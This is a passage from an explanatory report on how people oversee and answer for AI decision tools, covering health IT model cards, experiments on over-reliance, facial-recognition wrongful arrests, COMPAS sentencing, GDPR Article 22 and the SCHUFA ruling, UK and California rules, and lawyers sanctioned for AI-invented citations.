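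ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025 and did so in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule came out on 26 October, and the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed both the source attributes and the risk management duties completely. ONC retreated elsewhere, removing 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had planned.

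ONC argued that clinicians have neither the time nor the technical background to use model cards during care. When it introduced the cards, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later found no evidence of this benefit. Developers of certified records also objected that the rule applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar AI. The health department expects savings of $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

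Most of the public comments on the model cards opposed their removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters said the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians on a night shift. The California Department of Justice (2026) supported this point with findings from an inquiry it opened in 2022. Many hospitals told it that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and that they could see little of the models because vendors treated the details as proprietary. These responses show that hospitals lacked information, but not that model cards solved the problem, since the inquiry began before the cards existed.

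California also cites a 2019 study in *Science* of a tool that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The tool used the cost of past care as a proxy for medical need. Because Black patients have less access to care, less is spent on them, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. A buyer who reads that a tool predicts costs can ask whether costs are a good measure of need, but a nurse looking at one patient's score is very unlikely to discover the problem, however good the display is.

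### Does anyone read the documents?

Nobody seems to have counted how many users access source attributes. ONC said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had done so. The California Department of Justice responded that providers had told it they valued clear information from vendors. It also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but people who sincerely hold that view may still never open a model card.

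ONC's argument has a different weakness. It made its proposal about a year after the first cards appeared, and no rule required anyone to record who opened them. Software can easily log this, so ONC could have asked developers for the figures before it decided. It is probably right about clinicians at the bedside, but that doesn't settle whether a hospital's purchasing committee benefits from having the card once, before it signs a contract.

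Vendors fill in the cards themselves, which is a stronger reason for doubt. California mentions a health AI developer that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products, and concludes that regulators should improve the cards instead of abolishing them. A truthful card can also mislead, as Epic's accuracy figures for its first sepsis model did.

From late December, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer provides. Federal law still gives developers one reason to disclose some information, because decision support software is exempt from FDA regulation only if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations.

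Results from actual use can be more informative than anything a vendor writes in advance. Medicare is running a pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The designers may have meant the AI to refer every doubtful request to clinicians, so this share isn't an error rate. A hospital would want to know the same figure for its own tools, and can get it only by recording its staff's reviews.

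### Four signals and what they reveal

A caseworker cannot tell from even the best manual which outputs are wrong. Signals shown with each output can help, but different signals expose different errors.

| Signal | What the user can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Cases where the tool itself is unsure | Confident errors |
| Explanation | Faulty reasoning, or an input the user knows to be false | Facts the explanation leaves out, and errors in a persuasive argument |
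| Citation | Statements that the source doesn't support, and old or wrong sources | Omissions |
| Refusal | Questions the tool could not answer | Errors in the answers it does give |

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't show which of the high-confidence answers are wrong. Suppose the rulebook search gives 1,000 answers, 800 with a confidence of 95% and 200 with 60%. If those figures are accurate, 40 of the 95% answers and 80 of the 60% answers are wrong. A team that checks all 200 of the 60% answers can find 80 of the 120 errors. To find the other 40, it would have to check 800 answers that all have the same confidence. Bad input data make this worse. If the overpayment model is given the wrong person's pay record, nothing in its input signals the mistake, and it may give the claim a high probability because the record is clear.

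An explanation can expose that error if it lists the inputs behind the score. A caseworker who reads "monthly pay of £2,100" and knows that the claimant has not worked since the injury will check the record. Explanations from language models are less dependable because the model generates them as more text, which may not match the process that produced the answer. A refusal is easiest to interpret, but it helps only if the tool declines the right questions, which current models do imperfectly.

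### Puzzles and law school questions

How people respond to these signals seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

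Participants got 37% of the puzzles right on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. The explanations and heatmaps left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but raised people's confidence in their answers from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The second experiment gave ten such puzzles to 100 people in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. The researchers chose six puzzles that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. People working alone got 25% right, while the four groups with AI got between 54% and 61%, with no significant differences among them. When the AI was wrong, people who saw probabilities found the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 16% for those who saw written explanations, but the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical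 significance.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of a fixed rule that would accept the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise keep the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of AI errors that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule accepts the AI's high-confidence errors.

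The third experiment used ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people in four groups of 20 saw answers from ChatGPT-5, again with six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
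| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped a great deal. Only the group that saw them was more accurate than the AI alone (60%), and even this group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The paper prints identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's errors, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

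The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the text on the screen and notice where the argument goes wrong. Checking a written description against a pattern of shapes is much harder. If this is right, an explanation of a disability claim would help mainly when the relevant records are next to it. However, the groups were small, and the AI was wrong far more often than most office tools are.

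### Chat window or dashboard

Screen layout also affects how easily people can check information. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chat interface with a dashboard of charts and tables for manufacturing decisions. They assigned each of 134 industrial decision-makers to one interface and gave everyone three increasingly complex tasks. The harder tasks required people to find and combine more pieces of information.

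People reported less mental workload with the chat interface and finished the easier tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface consistently made people more accurate, and people did not prefer the chat as the sole basis for later decisions. Self-reported skill with data made no reliable difference. The experiment measured only people's stated willingness to rely on each system, so it can't show whether they would have followed a wrong answer.

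Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chat, for quick access, with a lasting visual overview that lets people verify the evidence. This fits the caseworker's tools quite well. A chat window is fine for asking which rule covers part-time work. But to weigh several medical reports against each other, the caseworker needs to see them together, and answers in a chat scroll off the screen.

### Do explanations and links reduce over-reliance?

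Explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance. They were associated with the most corrected errors on the LSAT questions and the fewest on the puzzles, and they made no difference in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Figliè and colleagues cite research linking over-reliance to difficult tasks and more elaborate explanations. A longer explanation takes more work to check, and readers may see its length as a sign of care.

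Cohen and colleagues did not test citations. The closest evidence comes from a study by Chanda and colleagues, in which doctors gave up correct answers more often when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. So a citation can increase over-reliance if the reader misjudges it, and presumably also if the reader never opens it and takes its presence as proof that the answer is right.

Links to sources are still useful. Without them, a caseworker who doubts a statement has to search the whole file, which few people will do under pressure. A display that puts the source sentence beside the statement should work better than a footnote number, because checking takes less effort.

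### A better display for the file summary

For the claimant with the back injury, part of a useful summary might look like this.

| Statement | Source | Date of record |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant diagnosed a slipped disc | Page 87, hospital report | 3 March 2026 |
| The claimant earned £2,100 in August | Page 112, pay record | 31 August 2026 |
| A physiotherapist noted better movement | Page 41, clinic notes | 12 June 2024 |

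The caseworker can follow the link to page 112 and see that the date of birth on the pay record isn't the claimant's. The date on the last row shows that the improvement came almost two years before the diagnosis, so the caseworker can tell without opening page 41 that the improvement is weak evidence of the claimant's present condition.

Catching omissions requires a different feature. The software can easily list every page that no statement cites, along with the type and date of each record and any scan it could not read. If it skipped a whole report, the caseworker would see that report in the list. But suppose page 87 contains a diagnosis and, two lines below it, the finding that the claimant can't sit for more than twenty minutes. If the summary cites page 87 only for the diagnosis, the page would not appear in the list, and the list would not alert the caseworker to the missing finding.

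The agency could deal with this by giving the tool a fixed list of topics that are relevant under the agency's rules, such as sitting, standing, lifting and current earnings. For each topic, the tool would have to cite a record or display "nothing found". In a claim about a back injury, "sitting: nothing found" would be suspicious and give the caseworker a reason to open the hospital report. The list covers only topics that someone thought to include, so it cannot replace reading some files in full.

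### The cost of checking

If the summary contains 40 statements, and following a link and reading the passage takes 30 seconds, checking every statement takes 20 minutes. If the summary saves 23 minutes, as in the Home Office pilot, the net saving is only 3 minutes. Without links, each check might take two minutes, or 80 minutes in total, and the agency would do better without the tool.

But the caseworker doesn't need to check everything. Let *q* be the chance that a statement is wrong, *c* the time a check takes and *H* the harm from an error that gets through, measured in minutes of work. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

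*q* × *H* > *c*.

If one statement in 40 is wrong, *q* is 2.5%. A 30-second check is then worthwhile if an error would cause more than 20 minutes of extra work, and a two-minute check is worthwhile if it would cause more than 80 minutes. A misspelt ward name would cause less than 20 minutes of work, so neither check is worthwhile for it. A wrong wage or a missed medical finding can lead to an appeal that takes staff many hours. The claimant may also go without money in the meantime, and this harm isn't included in staff time.

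The calculation is optimistic because people sometimes look at the evidence without taking it in. If they catch only half the errors they look at, the threshold with links doubles to 40 minutes, but every fact that could decide the claim is still worth checking. Checking a dozen such facts takes six minutes, and another five for the list of uncited pages would leave the caseworker with about half of the original saving. An agency can test these guesses by timing staff on closed files, with and without links, before it counts the full 23 minutes as a benefit.

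## Rules on how the output may be used

A good display makes an output easier to check, but users don't have to check it, and they can rely too heavily on even a correct output. Some rules therefore limit what an output may justify. Many American police forces, for example, treat a face recognition match as a lead to investigate and not as grounds for an arrest. Other rules, mostly in data protection law, give people extra rights when no person really made the decision affecting them.

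### From an image to an arrest

A face recognition search usually starts with a still from a security camera, called the probe image. The software converts the face into numbers and compares them with those for the faces in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence photos. It typically returns a list of images ranked by similarity, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Policy* (2023). Unless the operator sets a minimum similarity, the software returns a list even if the offender isn't in the database. The person at the top may be a stranger who looks more like the offender than anyone else in the database does.

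An examiner picks a possible match from the list and passes it to a detective, who should look for other evidence, such as where the person was that day. Some detectives instead go straight to a line-up, in which a witness looks at the person's photo among several others. If the witness picks it, the detective applies for a warrant, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe this person committed the crime. The judge usually knows only what the detective wrote in the application.

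A line-up identification adds much less evidence when the suspect was found by face recognition than when police found the suspect some other way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of leads point to the real offender, and a witness picks the real offender out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a stolen phone, for instance, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 72%. But face recognition selects people because they resemble the offender, so the witness might pick an innocent suspect 50% of the time. The same identification then raises the probability only to 34%. This example shows why the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued in a court brief that an identification based solely on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive.

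### The wrongful arrests

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The real number may be higher, since an innocent person without an alibi can't easily show that the match was wrong. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches led to correct arrests.

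The Florida man, Robert Dillon, lives in Fort Myers. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. According to ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance photos through the software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a line-up, and police got a warrant with no other evidence.

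Dillon's lawyers allege that the detective knew of evidence in their client's favour and left it out of the warrant application. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists the poor quality of the probe image, Dillon's denial and physical differences between him and the suspect. A search of a licence plate database had also indicated that his vehicles weren't in the county around the day of the incident. If the allegations are true, the judge had no way of knowing how weak the match was.

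Others have spent far longer in custody. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. Common Dreams reports that another Florida resident, Beau Burgess, was wrongfully arrested in 2025, and that Jalil Richardson said he spent over 50 days in jail as a suspected vehicle thief. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Richardson after his time sheets showed he was working in North Carolina at the time of the theft.

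*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a further case from Jacksonville. A 38-year-old man whom Payne calls Nick lost $45,000, and a court order required him to live apart from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived. As with the pay record in the wrong claimant's file, correcting an error in one place did not remove it everywhere.

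The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office defended itself in Richardson's case by calling face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators". Detroit's police chief similarly said in 2023 that the software did what it was designed to do in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom his officers had arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the lead detective knew no witness had described a pregnant carjacker, but didn't go back to ask about it. The line-up also included the same image of Woodruff that the software had matched.

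The police reasonably point out that the software produced only a possible match and that officers chose to investigate no further. If so, more accurate software alone will not solve the problem, and the police need rules about what officers do with a match.

### What stricter rules require

The simplest rule is to treat a face recognition match only as a lead. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the police in Florence, Kentucky, already had a similar rule when a detective allegedly relied only on a match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check fraud suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

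A lead-only rule might not have protected Dillon. A detective can easily break the rule because there may be nobody checking whether it is followed. A detective can also satisfy it with very little extra evidence, since a line-up counts as something more than a match.

Another approach is to have more people review each match. Detroit's 2023 policy required two examiners and a supervisor to corroborate each search. The EU's AI Act will require two competent people to confirm an identification by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police. Extra reviewers can catch a careless choice, but they help less when the match is a true lookalike, because they are all comparing the same two faces.

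In 2024, Detroit agreed to limit how its police use facial recognition matches, to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man its officers had wrongly arrested. The city admitted no liability (ACLU, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024). According to a summary by the ACLU (2024), a detective who has a match must also have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before holding a line-up. A match plus a line-up is never enough to seek an arrest warrant. The detective must document the independent steps that establish probable cause, and two supervisors must sign off on them. Investigators must also record details of each search, including the image quality.

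The settlement also required training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. It required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the terms for four years, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*.

Lengel (2026) reports in *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* that Detroit's police used the software 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023. The department attributes the fall to the stricter policy, according to BridgeDetroit. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no breaches of the policy in 2025.

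This is decent evidence that the rules changed behaviour, but nine searches are too few to show whether they made each search more reliable. The rules may work mostly by convincing detectives that a search isn't worth the effort. That prevents wrongful arrests, but it may also leave some crimes unsolved, and the figures don't show how many. Still, a detective who can't find any independent evidence against a suspect probably shouldn't arrest that person.

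### What the courts have accepted

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the Florence detective, Ryan Kilmer. He held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened.

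The ruling helps someone in Osorio's position more than someone in Dillon's, whose warrant rested on a match and a witness. But Meredith also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. That reasoning could matter in any case where police concealed the weakness of a match.

Courts have ruled differently on police use of face recognition. An Ohio trial court threw out evidence from a search that relied on it, but an appeals court reversed that order in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert*. The ACLU argued that the detective hid the use of the software and told the judge there had been an "identification". ID Tech reports that New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, which would mean defendants there don't have to win the argument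 case by case.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge it.

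In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. A judge may consider a score, for example when deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, but may not use it to determine whether the offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn judges about the secrecy of the method, the lack of a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and studies suggesting that the tool rates minority offenders as high risk too often. The reports must also state that the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular person who will reoffend.

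Like Detroit's rules, these limits require support from something other than the tool, but it is much harder to tell whether a score affected a sentence than whether a detective has a second piece of evidence. A judge who has read "high risk" can list the offender's record and the seriousness of the crime, sincerely believe these justified the sentence, and still have added a year because of the score. The Loomis judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

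The warnings are also hard to act on. A judge who learns that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include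 its own safeguards.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't always take an information tool outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

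The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

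The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score came about. In February 2025, the court held in another case that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach such a result.

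A supplier of a score therefore can't rely on a contract clause saying that humans decide. The court's test depends on what clients do with the score, whereas the AI Act's high-risk category depends mostly on the purpose the provider states. The court set no threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores surely relies on the scores strongly, but one that refuses 60% may or may not. A high rate could also mean that the lender's staff examined every application properly and found the score usually right, so the rate of agreement with the score can't settle the matter alone.

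The benefits agency has the same problem. If its staff open a review whenever the overpayment score is high and suspend payments during the review, a court could well treat the score as the decision.

### Attempts to amend Article 22

The EU has not amended Article 22 so far, but the European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. These changes are in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments, which are already law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions and objects that the Commission wants to move away from the ban and make automated decisions easier.

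Member states seemed reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have removed those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the preamble to a later draft specified that people have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 and now has to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until they agree, the old wording and the SCHUFA judgment remain in force.

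### Britain since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Most significant decisions can now be fully automated if the organisation provides safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026 people have had the right to receive information about such a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they would apply to automated decisions based on the medical reports in a disability claim.

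A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, but it doesn't list what a reviewer must do. Ministers can add detail through regulations. Official guidance from before the change expected reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation and to have the authority and competence to go against it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, asks for review that is timely, meaningful and competent.

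Oddly, the new law's four safeguards cover someone refused by a computer but not someone refused by an official who followed a computer's recommendation, provided the official's involvement was meaningful. Huq points out that this is true even where AI materially influenced the outcome. A benefit claimant can usually appeal either way, but may never learn that there was a recommendation to challenge. The SCHUFA judgment might have helped, but it came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but aren't bound by it.

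### California's test for the reviewer

California's privacy agency has issued regulations for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the main duties from 1 January 2027. Businesses must tell people in advance that they will use the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it was used.

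The duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a score of 2 out of 5, without opening the application, would fail the second condition. The regulations cover businesses but not public agencies, so they would not apply to an agency caseworker who read only the score.

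This is clearer than the British test, and it usefully requires reviewers to know how to interpret the output, which "meaningful" only implies. A reviewer who takes a 30% chance of overpayment as proof of dishonesty wouldn't meet that requirement. But the regulations don't require the business to show that its reviewers catch errors. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, which would have brought in many more information tools, but the agency dropped that wording.

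California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law even to systems that only facilitate a human decision about a job. They also require employers to keep the related records for four years.

### The duty to inquire

When a British official does make the decision, data protection law sets few requirements for how well the official must understand the tool. Huq argues that an older common-law rule addresses this. It requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides, and is known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside.

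Tameside's council had agreed to turn its selective grammar schools into comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in the short time before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with the original scheme, but the courts ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

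Similarly, a caseworker with a tool may know that the score is high but not whether the tool works for people like the claimant. Huq therefore argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the tool. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, also warns that an authority may be in difficulty if it can't explain the provenance, relevance or quality of key input data.

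However, courts intervene over inadequate inquiries only in extreme cases. In a 2014 judgment about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself decides what inquiries to make. A claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely that further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more irrational it is to know nothing about the tool's reliability.

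Huq's version requires less of the courts, so they are more likely to accept it, but it may also achieve less. Under it, a court would probably fault an agency that bought the overpayment score based on a brochure, never tested it and lets it settle most reviews, but probably not one that ran a modest pilot. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) finds that the Home Office did not adequately assess how its tools affect the quality of decisions. The Home Office could answer that its pilot compared decisions made with and without summaries. A judge who applied the 2014 standard might accept that, even though specialists had removed the faulty summaries before the comparison.

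No caseworker can validate a model alone, so in practice the duty would have to fall on the agency. It could test the tool once, keep the results up to date and tell its staff what they need to know. The duty might even apply to information that nobody has gathered, such as the number of overpayments that a tool misses. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether people can use the Tameside duty to challenge public bodies for failing to collect data.

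### The criticism that people can't correct the tools

Rules about human involvement are based on the assumption that a person who checks carefully will notice when the tool is wrong. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty tools, because the agency and the vendor can blame the human overseer.

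Most of the experiments since then support the first part of his argument. Many doctors gave up correct answers when a model contradicted them, and people working with AI generally did worse than the better of the two alone. Training and explanations helped only sometimes. None of the legal tests would have detected the doctors' mistakes, because the doctors had authority and competence and looked at the relevant information.

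Defenders of the rules can reply that catching some errors is better than catching none. Staff on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline noticed many of the scores that were too low. A person can also learn facts that are missing from a tool's data. Richardson had time sheets, and the police would have learned more from one phone call to his employer than from a better algorithm. Apart from accuracy, defenders can argue that someone about to lose their income has a claim to be heard by a person who can respond to what they say, and to know who is responsible for the outcome.

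These are good reasons to keep a person in the decision, but weaker reasons to trust that person to make an unreliable tool safe. Green objects to using the rules for that second purpose, though he doesn't propose full automation. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This is close to Huq's reading of the Tameside duty, except that Green would put the burden on the agency in advance, while a claimant who relies on Tameside has to sue afterwards.

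The criticism applies less to Detroit's rules because they don't depend on anyone spotting a false match. A detective who is fooled by the resemblance may still fail to get a warrant for lack of other evidence. A benefits agency could similarly forbid staff to suspend a payment because of a score unless they have also confirmed a specific fact, such as the claimant's earnings, with its original source. Such rules suit summaries less well, because a summary can only be checked against the file it summarizes.

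### Records that would show real review

An organisation that claims its staff, rather than its software, make decisions should be able to prove it. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court ruled on Uber's decision to deactivate drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the employees knew or were qualified to do.

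A good record of a review would include the caseworker's view before seeing the score, the output as it appeared on the screen, and the final decision with the facts that supported it. A signature, a ticked box or a log of the pages the caseworker opened proves very little. Detroit's detectives have to write down their independent steps for much the same reason. "Payslip confirmed with employer on 4 May" is better evidence of a review than "agreed with assessment". The agency should also record how many cases each person handled in a day, since someone with three minutes per file can't have considered all the relevant data.

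Individual records can't show whether review works overall. Agencies often quote the share of outputs that staff overrule, but this figure is ambiguous. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 1,000 claims and staff overrule it on 10. The staff may be accepting its recommendations without checking them, or the tool may be right 99% of the time. The agency could test this by having experienced staff re-decide a random sample of 100 of the other 990 claims without seeing the tool's recommendations. If they find that 8 of the 100 refusals were wrong, about 79 of the 990 were. Even if all 10 overrules were correct, the original staff caught only about 11% of the tool's errors. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%, but even at 20% the review would be hard to call meaningful.

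None of the laws described here requires this kind of test. A regulator could ask for it without changing the law, by deciding that an organisation that has never tested its reviewers can't show their involvement is meaningful. Redoing 100 decisions would take perhaps several weeks of a caseworker's time, which is a substantial burden for a small council with one tool but a minor one for a department that handles hundreds of thousands of claims a year.

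## Who is responsible when the information is wrong

Good records of a review also matter after someone is harmed, because a court must work out who could have prevented the error. That might be the decision maker who relied on a wrong output, the deployer that installed the tool, the provider that built it or the supplier of its data. Most claims are for negligence, which requires the injured person to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, which applies mainly to defective products, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

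### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have held lawyers responsible for AI errors more often than any other profession. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by the citations after the airline couldn't find the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He had no objection to lawyers using AI, as long as they checked what they filed.

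Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

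The highest sum was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that it was a cover-up to delete the fake cases but keep the legal claims they were meant to support. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Some lawyers lose the right to practise. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes one who answered a request for four missing cases with 1,395 pages that didn't contain them. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November, partly for neglecting other clients.

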